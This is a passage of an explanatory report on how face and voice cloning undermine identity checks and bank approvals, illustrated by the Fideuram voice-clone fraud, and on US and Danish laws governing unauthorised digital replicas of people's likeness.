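People who log in with a key don't need a face the system can recognise, but they do need to own and look after a device. EPIC and the ACLU report that when American states made people verify their identity online to get unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic, those without a smartphone camera or reliable internet could not get their money when they most needed it. They were disproportionately Black, Latino and Indigenous people, people with disabilities and people in rural areas. A service that accepted only passkeys on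 smartphones would exclude many of the same people.

Families often share a phone. NIST recommends that public services let several people register the same device, but sharing makes it less safe to assume that whoever holds the device owns the account. If a mother and her adult son both know the PIN, either can use the other's passkeys. Separate security keys, small devices that plug into a computer or tap against a phone, would solve this for families who can afford them and have a computer.

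The cheapest substitute is a password and a printed list of one-time codes. NIST also counts the list as something the user has. It needs no battery, camera or phone contract, and a service can cancel it and mail a new one. But its owner can be tricked into typing a code into a fake website or reading one to a caller, so people who rely on the list because they lack other equipment have the weakest protection against impostors.

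## Where a face or voice still decides who someone is

A passkey proves that whoever is logging in has the key registered to the account. But someone opening an account has no key yet, someone who has lost their phone may no longer have one, and someone answering a call usually has only the caller's voice to go by. In these situations, a good copy of a face or voice can still be enough to impersonate someone.

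### Opening an account

*Identity proofing* establishes who a person is when they open or recover an account. NIST's rules, SP 800-63A-4, divide the process into three steps. First, the service collects enough documents and details to pick out one real person. It then checks that the documents are genuine and that the details match reliable records. Finally, it checks that the documents belong to the applicant, a check that a copied face can undermine.

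Suppose a bank asks for a selfie and a picture of a driving licence, and compares the two faces. Some face-swap tools need only one image, so a thief who has a picture of someone's licence can use the portrait on it to fake the selfie. The same stolen picture may then provide both the document and the face that the bank checks against it.

NIST also lets services verify applicants without comparing faces. The table lists the permitted methods and what an impostor would need for each, besides the victim's details or documents.

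| Method | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|
| Code sent to the applicant's phone or address | Access to the victim's phone or post |
| Login to an existing account, or a signed digital credential | The victim's login or device |
| Small payment whose value the applicant reports back | A view of the victim's bank account |
| Comparison of faces in person | A close resemblance or a convincing mask |
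| Comparison of faces by an employee over the internet | A face swap that convinces a person |
| Comparison by software | A face swap or mask that fools the software |

A copied face is no use against the first three methods, but they have other weaknesses. For instance, a thief may persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. NIST therefore recommends checking whether a number has recently moved and how long the customer has had it. NIST also bars services from verifying people by asking personal questions, but allows such questions as an extra fraud check.

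The highest of NIST's three levels of identity proofing requires a meeting with a trained employee, who must collect at least one biometric. The two lower levels allow remote checks, with or without an employee. At the middle level, a service may compare faces later, using a picture or video the person has uploaded. According to the vendor iProov (2025), a service that does this must look for presentation attacks and analyse the media for signs of AI generation. These requirements are sensible, but the service still depends on detectors that often do worse on fakes from new generators.

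Services can also use kiosks. In a remote check the applicant controls the device, but at a kiosk the service owns the camera, so an impostor cannot simply install a virtual one and has to hold up a picture or wear a mask.

In-person checks cost more and exclude people who cannot easily travel. They are also open to fraud, because an employee can collude with the applicant, and NIST requires services to guard against this. For people who lack the usual documents, NIST provides for *trusted referees*, who have extra training in handling exceptions, and *applicant references*, who can vouch for someone who is homeless, for example. A service that offers only a selfie check has neither option for helping a genuine applicant whom the software rejects.

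After a successful check, the service sends a notice to an address it has confirmed. If an impostor used the victim's real address, the victim at least finds out about the new account.

### Getting back into an account

An impostor who can't use someone's passkey can claim to have lost it. If the service then accepts a selfie as proof of identity, a copied face is enough to enrol a new passkey and bypass the old one.

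NIST tells services to document when they will verify a user's identity again, such as during account recovery. Its login rules also allow recovery without another face check. The user can enter a recovery code they saved when setting up the account, receive a code at an address the service has already confirmed, or get help from contacts they named in advance.

People can lose a saved code, either by losing the paper it is written on or by keeping it on the phone they have just lost. If the service falls back on a selfie for everyone who says they have no code, an impostor will also claim to have none.

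A waiting period makes this fallback safer. The service can send notice of the recovery attempt to every device and address on the account, then wait, say, three days before adding the new key, so that the real owner has time to object. A genuine customer would be locked out for those three days, which may be acceptable for a savings account but not for the account someone uses to buy food.

### A signed credential instead of a selfie

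A *digital identity wallet* is an app that stores signed statements about its owner. Suppose Anna wants to open a bank account. A government office has already checked who she is and signed a record containing her name, date of birth and a public key. The matching private key is on her phone.

The bank sends a new random challenge and asks for Anna's name and date of birth. Once she approves, the wallet sends the signed record and signs the challenge with her private key. The bank then checks the office's signature to confirm that nobody has changed the record, and the phone's signature to confirm that the record comes from the device it was issued to. A thief who has copied only the record therefore cannot use it.

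Wallets can also reveal less than an ordinary identity card. The office can sign a list of hashes instead of the details themselves, with each hash computed from one detail and a random number. To prove only her date of birth, Anna sends that date, its random number and the signed list. The bank hashes the date and random number together and finds the result in the list, but learns nothing about her name or address. Without the random numbers, the bank could hash every likely name and look for a match.

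NIST accepts signed digital credentials in person and online, and gives mobile driving licences as an example of digital evidence. With such a credential, the bank never compares Anna's face with anything, so a stranger who has copied her face gains nothing. If she loses her phone, the office can revoke the credential and issue a new one tied to a new key.

However, the office must first establish who Anna is, and must do so again when she replaces her phone. If it relies on a selfie, the face check has only moved from the bank to the office. An impostor who passed it would get a genuine credential in her name, and every bank that trusts the office would accept it. Still, one office can check identities much more carefully than hundreds of companies that each want to enrol customers in a few minutes, for example by asking Anna to come in person.

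The European Union's 2024 regulation on digital identity gave every member state until late December 2026 to offer at least one digital identity wallet. Banks and other companies that must use strong customer authentication got about a year longer to accept wallets. Using a wallet is voluntary, and companies must keep offering other ways to prove identity. Selfie checks will therefore remain common for some time, and a criminal can choose one even if the victim has a wallet.

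### Voice recognition at banks

Private banks do not have to follow NIST's ban on voice logins. NIST itself allows software to compare voiceprints in identity proofing, although few identity documents contain one.

In November 2024 a BBC reporter used a clone of her own voice to get past the voice checks at two British banks, Santander and Halifax. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint for large transfers, and called this crazy. Italian banks faced similar questions in October 2026 and described their countermeasures against improper access with cloned voices in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026).

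The most obvious countermeasure is a detector of synthetic speech, but earlier results suggest that it would not be enough. The verifier tested by Hong and colleagues accepted 82.7% of the best clones, and Selvarajan's detector missed 42.4% of clones after someone had played them through a loudspeaker. If a bank used both and their errors were independent, the share of clones that got through would be

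0.827 × 0.424 ≈ 35%.

The two figures come from different experiments, so a bank's result may differ. Still, a voice check with a detector may be far too weak to rely on for approving a payment.

Dropping voice recognition does not make telephone banking safe if employees go back to asking for a mother's maiden name. Criminals can often find the answers to such questions in leaked data or on social media. A bank could instead treat the voice like a username, using it to find the caller's account and then having the caller confirm their identity in the bank's app.

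### How €95 million left Fideuram

Voice cloning can cost a bank money even if the bank doesn't use voice recognition. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini was chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. He received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with a foreign deal. Someone posing as Paolo Nastasi, a senior lawyer whom Molesini knew, then phoned and offered to act as an intermediary. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm gave the account details. On Molesini's instructions, Fideuram's finance department sent about €95 million abroad.

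*Corriere della Sera* broke the story in late September. The fraudsters used both messages and a cloned voice, but later accounts differ in emphasis, and *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) puts the messages in its headline. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that AI had replicated the lawyer's voice. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows *Corriere*, gives the same sequence and says that Molesini thought he recognised Nastasi. The approach in Messina's name came in writing. The evidence for the voice clone is second-hand, but the main accounts agree that one was used.

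The fraudsters deceived people who had the authority to move the money. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) points out that they did not have to break into any computer system. The published accounts give no sign that a biometric system was involved, so neither a better voice verifier nor a passkey would have helped.

The most detailed account, *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), draws on a seizure decree from a Milan court. It appeared on a little-known site, but its dates and main figures match those in the Italian press. The false Messina wrote from a different number than the one Molesini had for the real Messina. Before Molesini asked the head of treasury for the transfers, the fraudsters had also written to the head of treasury, posing as the company's chief executive and telling him to expect the request. Molesini's request therefore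 seemed to confirm what he had already heard.

The accounts also differ on the loss. Reuters reports that some €36 million is missing, but also that Fideuram recovered about €53 million of the €95 million, which would leave €42 million. Williams's figures from the decree are consistent. Of €95.18 million, a bank in Hong Kong returned €42.565 million and a Portuguese bank blocked €13.1 million, leaving about €39.5 million. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same loss.

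Besides the Fideuram case, Milan prosecutors are investigating two others that involve voice cloning, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026). In one, a manager at another bank authorised about €24 million in transfers in May. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Both banks have recovered part of the money, and prosecutors have not linked the three investigations. La Stampa identifies the two banks as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank.

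Frauds of this kind are older than voice cloning. In 2018 an American court sentenced a member of a ring that had posed as executives and asked employees to pay for "secret" takeovers, according to Williams. Cloning makes the story more convincing to victims who would once have believed it only from a voice they knew.

### Checks that do not depend on recognising anyone

The simplest check is to hang up and call back on a number already on file. A fraudster can fake a voice and often the caller ID, but usually can't answer a call to the real person's phone. Molesini already had a number for Messina, and calling it before the first transfer would probably have prevented all eleven.

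The person who receives the request has to choose the channel used to verify it. Il Post describes a 2024 case in Hong Kong in which an employee distrusted a message about a confidential transaction. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference, where a deepfake of the finance chief confirmed the order, and the company lost $25 million. At Fideuram too, the message, the call and the emails that seemed to confirm each other all came from the same fraudsters.

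Calling back takes a few minutes, and an employee may hesitate to question a superior who has asked for secrecy. A company can make this easier by requiring the call for every large payment to a new account, no matter who asks, so the employee can follow a rule without accusing anyone. Calling back fails if a thief has taken over the phone number, so for very large sums it is worth taking the time to check with a second contact, such as the person's office.

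*In-app confirmation*, suggested earlier for suspicious calls, protects a bank against someone who impersonates a customer. It gives much less protection when fraudsters have deceived the customer, who will think the payment is legitimate and approve it. Molesini would probably have confirmed the transfers in any app. A bank's app can also show whether one of its employees is really on the line, which helps customers who get a call from someone posing as the bank.

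Customers' patience limits how many security checks a bank can add. In a survey by the identity company Digidentity, 62% of British bank customers said they would accept at most two extra minutes of checks, according to SC Media UK's *British banking customers express concerns over AI deepfake security*. An app prompt fits easily within that limit, but a callback may not, so it makes sense for a bank to reserve calls for large or unusual payments.

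A *second approver* helps only if they check the request for themselves. Suppose a fraudster can deceive any one employee 20% of the time. Two employees who check independently will both be deceived only 4% of the time, but if the second trusts the first, the figure stays close to 20%. Fideuram had two senior people involved in the transfers, but the fraudsters had prepared the second one in advance. The second approver should therefore contact the supposed source of the order directly, and not just ask the colleague who passed it on. This takes more staff time and slows payments.

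Time also mattered in the Fideuram case. By Williams's account, a Portuguese bank raised the alarm on 25 February. Fideuram had sent €42.565 million to Hong Kong that day and got all of it back. It had sent the other €52.6 million or so to Portuguese companies on the previous two days, and only €13.1 million of that, about a quarter, was still there to block. Fraudsters try to move money on before anyone can freeze it, but the delay may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of payments went through different banks in different countries.

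A *delay* before money leaves an account gives people time to discover the fraud. A delay alone would not have been enough at Fideuram, because the alarm came from a Portuguese bank that had already received some of the money. If Fideuram had held every payment for two days, that bank would have had nothing suspicious to report by 25 February, and someone at Fideuram would have had to use the two days to call Messina. Delays also hold up honest payments, such as a deposit on a house, so banks usually have to limit them to new recipients and large amounts.

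Families can agree on a code word that a fraudster with a cloned voice wouldn't know, and ask for it when a relative calls in distress and wants money. An improvised question can work too. In 2024 a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the company's chief executive and asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

A code word is free and can be replaced if a stranger learns it. But people forget a word they never use, and a frightened parent may not think to ask for it. A fraudster can also explain away a wrong answer by saying the child is hurt or confused. Calling the child's own phone is a better first step, and the code word is most useful if nobody answers.

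## United States laws against unauthorised digital replicas

Callbacks and code words protect people whom a copy might deceive, but they don't help a voice actor when a company sells a clone of their voice, or a student whose classmates share a fabricated sexual picture of her. These people need a way to stop others from using the copy. American laws increasingly use the term *digital replica* for such a copy, meaning a realistic computer-generated imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Many of the rules build on an older right that lawmakers wrote with advertising in mind.

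### The right of publicity and its gaps

The *right of publicity* lets people control how others use their identity to make money. New York passed an early version in 1903, after its highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on advertising posters without asking her. The statute forbids using a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent.

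Because the right covers only commercial use, it does not address many of the harms that cloning causes. For example, it does not apply when someone clones a colleague's voice and sends a humiliating clip round the office, since they have not advertised or sold anything. Films, novels and songs are also mostly outside the right, even though people sell them, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects them as speech.

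Protection also depends on the state. The National Law Review points out that there is no federal right of publicity and that some states have none either.

Some states have protected voices less well than faces. In the 1980s, Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that California's statute covered only a person's actual voice, not imitations. Midler won under judge-made law instead, but the court limited its ruling to deliberate imitations of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, so an ordinary person whose voice a model has imitated could not rely on it.

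### What Tennessee and California have added

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify and attribute to a particular person, whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. The Act applies to anyone who publishes a person's voice or likeness knowing that they lack permission, so the victim does not have to show that the copy was used in advertising. It also covers software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist who has an exclusive contract with it.

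California's AB 2602 makes some digital replica clauses in performers' contracts unenforceable. For example, a contract might let a studio use an actor's replica "in any project" in place of work she would have done herself. That clause doesn't bind her if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and she had neither a lawyer nor a union agreement to protect her in the negotiation. The rest of the contract stays in force.

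Another California law, AB 1836, covers dead performers. For 70 years after a performer's death, a producer needs the rights holder's consent to use a digital replica of the performer in a film or sound recording. The minimum damages are $10,000, and the law makes exceptions for uses such as news, satire and documentaries. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2025.

### New York's two laws

New York adopted two separate laws in December 2025, one requiring disclosure and the other requiring consent (Debevoise, *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws*, 2025). Accounts of the new rules disagree on whether they require consent or only disclosure.

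The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires anyone who produces an advertisement to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. Audio advertisements are exempt. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law took effect on 9 June 2026.

This law requires a label on advertisements that use a synthetic performer, defined as one that viewers cannot recognise as any identifiable real performer. It therefore does not cover replicas of real people. If an advertiser uses a replica of a well-known actress, she has to sue under the 1903 statute. The law also gives individuals no express right to sue, according to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*, so enforcement will probably fall to the state's attorney general.

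The consent law protects only people who have died. An earlier version protected dead performers mainly against replicas that played fictional characters in scripted works or performed music live, and producers could avoid liability with a disclaimer in the credits. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) extends the rule to audiovisual works and sound recordings generally and removes the disclaimer defence. However, it now requires heirs to show that the user knowingly used an unauthorised replica.

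The performer's identity must also have had commercial value at death or because of it, so the family of an obscure stage actor may get nothing. According to Ochoa in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, the right lasts 40 years and applies only to people who died on or after 29 May 2021.

A stronger rule protects living fashion models. A company needs a model's written consent to use an AI replica of her face, body or voice, and this consent must be separate from her agency contract, as Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *New York Regulates AI Generated and Posthumous Images* describes. The consent must set out the scope, purpose, pay and duration, and a model can sue a company that ignores the rule.

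### Two voice actors against Lovo

Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage found that Lovo, a voice-cloning company that Consumer Reports later tested, was selling clones of their voices. Lovo offered them to subscribers under invented names, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context*, and the actors say professionals described the clones as identical to the originals.

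On 10 July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken let part of the voice actors' case against Lovo go ahead. The actors had sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr, and messages Lovo's staff sent there supported their claim that the company had used the recordings in ways the actors had not agreed to (Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025)). Fredrikson reports that the judge also allowed claims under New York's consumer protection law but dismissed the fraud claim.

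Lovo's main defence against the publicity claim was that New York's recent rule on digital replicas of the dead implied that the living had no such protection. Oetken rejected this because the older statute already covered living people. As Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains, he also reasoned that the statute protects identity and that a voice clone recognisably represents a person's identity. This reasoning is useful to other actors because it applied even though Lovo had never used the plaintiffs' names.

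Copyright helped the actors much less because it protects only particular recordings. Judge Oetken held that it covers neither the abstract qualities of a voice nor a new recording that merely imitates it. He also dismissed the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training on the actors' recordings, but only because they had not explained how the training took place, and he let them try again, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025).

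The ruling decided only which claims could proceed, and no later decision appears to have settled whether Lovo broke the law. Lehrman and Sage also had unusually good evidence, in the form of messages connecting Lovo to their recordings. An actor whose only evidence was a similar-sounding voice would face the attribution problem described earlier.

### A federal right in voice and likeness

Congress has been considering a right that would apply in every state. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), bill S. 4591, would let each person, whether a celebrity or a private individual, decide who may use a digital replica of their voice or visual likeness.

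The Judiciary Committee's version defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. It must appear in a recording, image, video or transmission in which the person did not perform, or one that materially alters the fundamental character of what they did. A cartoon of a senator is not a replica because it is not highly realistic. The definition also excludes authorised remixing and remastering.

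The right is a form of property, but its owner can only license it while alive, not sell it outright, and creditors cannot take it in a bankruptcy. A licence can last at most ten years and must be in writing, be signed and give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence for someone under 18 can last at most five years, needs court approval and ends when they turn 18. None of these conditions applies to a licence under a union agreement that deals with digital replicas.

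After death, the right passes to the heirs for ten years. They can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show authorised public use in the last two years of each period. The committee made this easy for entertainers' families by counting an old recording or film as public use if it is commercially available. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his heirs could register under the bill and keep the right until 2047. A private person's family would usually lose it after ten years.

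### Who would have to pay

The bill makes people and companies liable if they knowingly make an unauthorised replica available to the public. Creating one and keeping it on a private computer is not a violation.

Under the bill, a developer would be liable for a cloning tool that is designed primarily to copy one or more specifically identified people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A downloadable model that imitates one particular singer's voice would probably qualify. A general system such as Qwen3-TTS, which copies whatever voice the user supplies, probably would not, and its developer would not be liable for replicas that users made with it. The bill therefore places few restrictions on the most capable cloning tools.

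Under the bill, a website that hosts users' posts becomes liable only after it receives a proper notice or a court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one. Section 230, a federal law, normally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, but it does not cover intellectual property claims. The bill puts claims over replicas in that category.

The minimum damages depend on who broke the rules.

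| Violator | Minimum damages for a replica |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| Online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or display, up to $750,000 per work |

A service in the last row would reach the maximum after 150 copies or displays of one fake song. Victims can claim their actual losses and the violator's profits instead if these are higher, and a court can add punitive damages for malicious or fraudulent conduct.

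The committee added protection for accidental resemblance. Someone who publishes an invented face or voice is not liable if its resemblance to a real person is purely coincidental and that person is not publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value. A famous person can still sue over a coincidence, but must show that the publisher knew, or avoided knowing, that the face or voice was an unauthorised replica.

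### Notice, removal and counter-notice

Most people would use the bill by writing to a website, without ever going to court. For a site that hosts users' videos, the process would work as follows:

1. The person sends a signed notice that identifies the replica and where to find it. They state a good-faith belief that its use is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exceptions applies.
2. The website removes the replica as soon as is technologically and practically feasible, and tells both the person and the uploader.
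3. The website computes a *digital fingerprint* of the file, a short code that identifies this particular piece of material, and removes later uploads with the same fingerprint.
4. An uploader who thinks the removal was wrong can send a counter-notice explaining why, under penalty of perjury. The uploader must sign it in front of a notary, give a name and address, and accept the authority of an American court.
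5. The website may put the material back after at least 14 days, unless the person has sued by then.

The fingerprint saves the victim from reporting the same clip repeatedly, but how many copies it detects depends on the method. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a different fingerprint. Other methods can still match a clip after compression or cropping, and the bill lets each website choose its method, provided that it almost never gives two different works the same fingerprint. No such method will match the reported clip to a new one in which the same cloned voice says something else, so the victim has to find and report that clip too.

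### Exceptions, and what would happen to state laws

The bill exempts replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is the subject of the coverage or materially relevant to it. It also exempts commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Documentaries and biographical films may use replicas, even with some fictionalisation, unless the replica creates a false impression that the real person took part. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

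A label saying "made with AI" is not a defence, which helps voice actors who lose work to a clone even though everybody knows the voice is cloned.

The federal right would override state claims about replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, with large exceptions. States could keep claims that already existed on 2 January 2025, along with their laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's law meets the January cutoff easily, and California's two laws meet it by one day. New York widened its protection for dead performers in December 2025, so the federal right might override the added part but would leave the earlier, narrower version in place.

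### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Congress did not pass earlier versions of the bill. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the new version, which added the counter-notice, might have the best chance yet of passing. S&P Global reports that the bill's supporters include Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology companies.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* notes that Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt nevertheless raised free speech concerns, and that Democrat Alex Padilla mentioned the obligations on platforms.

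On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, one of the two lead sponsors, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. He offered to work with Blackburn but said the bill was not ready. Chris Coons, the other lead sponsor, called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

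The bill appears to have gone no further by early December. In June the House of Representatives had not begun committee work on its own version, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

Congress has passed a narrower law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. According to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025), the act makes it a federal crime to share nude images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence for images of adults is two years in prison.

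According to Capitol Releases, the Act also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that they know about. NO FAKES has no fixed deadline, so a slow website could argue that faster removal was not feasible.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection rules, can act against platforms that ignore the duty, but victims cannot sue a platform under the Act. The criminal rules applied immediately, while platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. By December, the duty had been enforceable for only about six months, which is too short to judge whether the removal deadline works on sites that resist.

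The Act covers only intimate visual images, so it doesn't help someone whose cloned voice appears in a fake confession or advertisement.

### How platforms look for copies

Removal rules help only people who know that a copy exists, so some platforms search for copies themselves. In October 2025, YouTube began offering *likeness detection* to creators in its revenue-sharing programme. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face. The software searches other people's uploads for that face and shows the creator the matches, and the creator decides which to report. At launch the tool covered only faces.

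Likeness detection compares faces instead of files, so it can find a newly generated video of the same person that fingerprint matching misses because the file is new.

However, a face match does not show that a video is fake. The tool can also bring up genuine interviews, clips that fans have reposted and videos of people who look similar. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a platform that compares one enrolled person with a million new videos, each showing one other person, will return about 100 videos of strangers. A celebrity can pay someone to sort through them, but a teacher would have to do it herself.

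Enrolment also creates another template that a thief could steal, so someone who mainly fears leaks may reasonably prefer not to enrol. NO FAKES would not require platforms to run such searches, because it would impose no general duty to monitor.

### Free speech and wrongful removal

Cruz asked whether the bill might cover satire from sites like The Onion, or AI-generated pictures like those Trump shares. Blackburn replied that it would not threaten free speech and that it targets scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Her argument is a good one in the courts, because the bill explicitly exempts satire and parody.

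The danger is greater before a case reaches a court, because a website that receives a notice has little reason to study whether a video is protected satire. It avoids liability by removing the video, but owes at least $25,000 if it keeps the video and a court later disagrees. The digital rights group EFF opposed the bill in June, saying that it would restrict protected parody, news and criticism and add "another layer of internet censorship" to existing removal systems.

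Under the bill, a website that reasonably believed something was not a replica would owe only actual damages. But a realistic parody is a replica, so this limit, as worded, would not help a website that had reasonably relied on the parody exception.

Supporters can point to the counter-notice and the penalties for abuse. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice owes at least $25,000, and a sender who fails to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as knowing. These penalties should discourage companies from sending careless notices in bulk, but they are less useful to a satirist who cannot afford to sue.

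The process also demands more of the uploader than of the person complaining. The person complaining can sign electronically, but the uploader has to visit a notary and reveal their name and address to someone they may have mocked. Even then, the website may decline to restore the video. If it agrees, the two-week wait is a long time during an election campaign. Letting uploaders sign electronically too would reduce this imbalance without weakening the right.

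### Signing a likeness away

Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and EFF have warned about "click-wrap" licences, which people accept by clicking a button. Letting people license their likeness gives companies a reason to ask for a licence in their standard terms.

Under the bill, a licence expires after ten years and needs a signature and a reasonably specific description, so a vague clause claiming "all rights in your likeness" should fail. But a click can count as a signature under American law, and a photo app could ask specifically for permission "to show AI-generated images of you in advertisements for this app". Someone who clicked without reading could find their face in those advertisements for ten years.

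California's contract law would not help users of a photo app, because it covers agreements for personal or professional services, and they aren't performing any. New York's rule for models suggests a better safeguard. If consent to a replica had to be in a separate document, people would at least notice that a company was asking for it.

### An anonymous fraudster

Blackburn presents the NO FAKES bill partly as protection against scams, but it would probably not cover a cloned voice used in a private phone call, because it applies to replicas that somebody makes available to the public. The fraudsters who deceived Fideuram's chairman used such a call to play a lawyer's cloned voice to one person.

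Even if a court took a broader view, the lawyer would first have to find out who had called. The bill lets a victim ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes an online service identify a user, but the service may have only a false name and a stolen card number. A fraudster abroad can ignore an American judgment, and another $5,000 is unlikely to deter someone who already risks prison for stealing millions. The developer of a general cloning tool would not have to pay either.

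The right is more useful against scams posted publicly, such as a fake video of a doctor recommending a worthless pill. The doctor can have the video taken down without knowing who made it, because the notice goes to the website. But the scammer can generate a new version within minutes, and the doctor has to find it before viewers send money.

### Withdrawing a licence

Suppose a narrator licenses her voice to an audiobook publisher for ten years and regrets it after two. NO FAKES gives her no right to withdraw early. She can leave only if the contract allows it, the publisher agrees, or the publisher breaks the terms badly enough for her to end the agreement.

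When the licence ends, the publisher needs her permission to use her voice in new books. But the bill lets it keep using replicas already made under the licence, in the ways the licence allowed. Fifty audiobooks in her cloned voice could stay on sale, competing with the ones she narrates herself. The rule has a reasonable basis, since few publishers would pay for a book they might have to destroy ten years later.

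The new limits would apply only to licences signed after the bill became law. An actor who gave a company permanent rights to her voice in 2024 would still be bound by that contract.

The bill also does not require a company to delete the cloning model when a licence ends. If someone copies the model while the company still has it, the copy can keep producing the narrator's voice. A narrator who wants the model deleted has to put that in the contract, along with a way to verify the deletion.

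## Denmark's bill and personality rights outside the United States

Many countries protect a person's name, image and voice through *personality rights*. These treat a likeness as part of the person, like honour or privacy, so they can cover harms unrelated to advertising. Danish courts, for example, recognise that commercial use of a person's picture requires consent, and that even a private person can be entitled to compensation when a picture is published unlawfully. The Danish government now wants to add a written rule on digital imitations and, unusually, to put it in the Copyright Act.

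### A bill that parliament has not passed

On 26 June 2025, Denmark's three governing parties and six others agreed to propose a law giving people copyright in their own faces. Many web pages wrongly state that Denmark granted this right in 2025. The first draft, which went out for consultation in July, had a start date of 31 March 2026. The same date appears in an unofficial translation, *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025).

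Because the rules would affect online services, Denmark had to notify the European Commission before adopting them. The notification, Kulturministeriet's *Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), is dated 31 October 2025, and the accompanying draft moved the start date to 1 July 2026. The Commission issued comments on 3 February 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* calls them an opinion, but cites an article of the EU directive that provides for comments. Denmark must take the comments into account as far as possible, but they do not block the law.

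The bill then lapsed with the 2026 election. Culture Minister Zenia Stampe introduced a new one on 8 October 2026 and hopes it can take effect at the turn of the year, according to Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026). Parliament still had to approve it, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), and does not appear to have done so by early December.

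Press accounts of the October bill match the earlier proposal on the main points. The detailed rules below come from the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the version Denmark notified in 2025, and the October bill may differ on some of them.

### What the general right covers

A new section 73a would require a person's consent before a realistic digital imitation of their appearance, voice, movements or other physical characteristics could be made available to the public. The right would belong to everyone, including foreigners, and last until 50 years after the year of death.

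An imitation is realistic if people could confuse it with the real person. A drawn portrait would not count, nor would a picture that turns someone into an alien or places them in an obvious fantasy world. A lifelike picture with discreet fangs or elven ears added might still count. An imitation of a single characteristic, such as a distinctive voice, can also count if it could cause confusion by itself.

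This line could be difficult to apply to video games. A game that puts a politician among dragons would probably be lawful, while a football game with lifelike copies of real players would need their consent. A developer that lets users design and share characters cannot easily tell when a character looks like a real person. The draft does not require intent, so it also covers people who share an imitation by accident or because they think it is genuine.

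The right covers sharing an imitation but not making one. Somebody could clone a friend's voice and play it at a private party without breaking the rule. The cloned phone call to Fideuram's chairman would also fall outside it, because only one person heard the call. Danish criminal law already covers some of what the bill leaves out. Improperly impersonating someone by using their name or picture can lead to a fine or up to six months in prison, and a fraudster can also be charged with fraud. Unjustifiably producing manipulated sexual material of a real person is a crime even if nobody shares it.

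Labelling an imitation as digital would matter far more under the Danish draft than under the American NO FAKES bill, where a label is no defence. The Danish ministry assumes in its notes that a clearly labelled imitation will not normally cause confusion, so section 73a would usually not apply. This is a serious weakness for people whose complaint is not about deception. If someone published a lifelike video of a teacher in a humiliating scene, with "AI-generated" written across the picture throughout, the teacher would probably have to rely on other rules, such as those on defamation or data protection.

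### A separate right for performers

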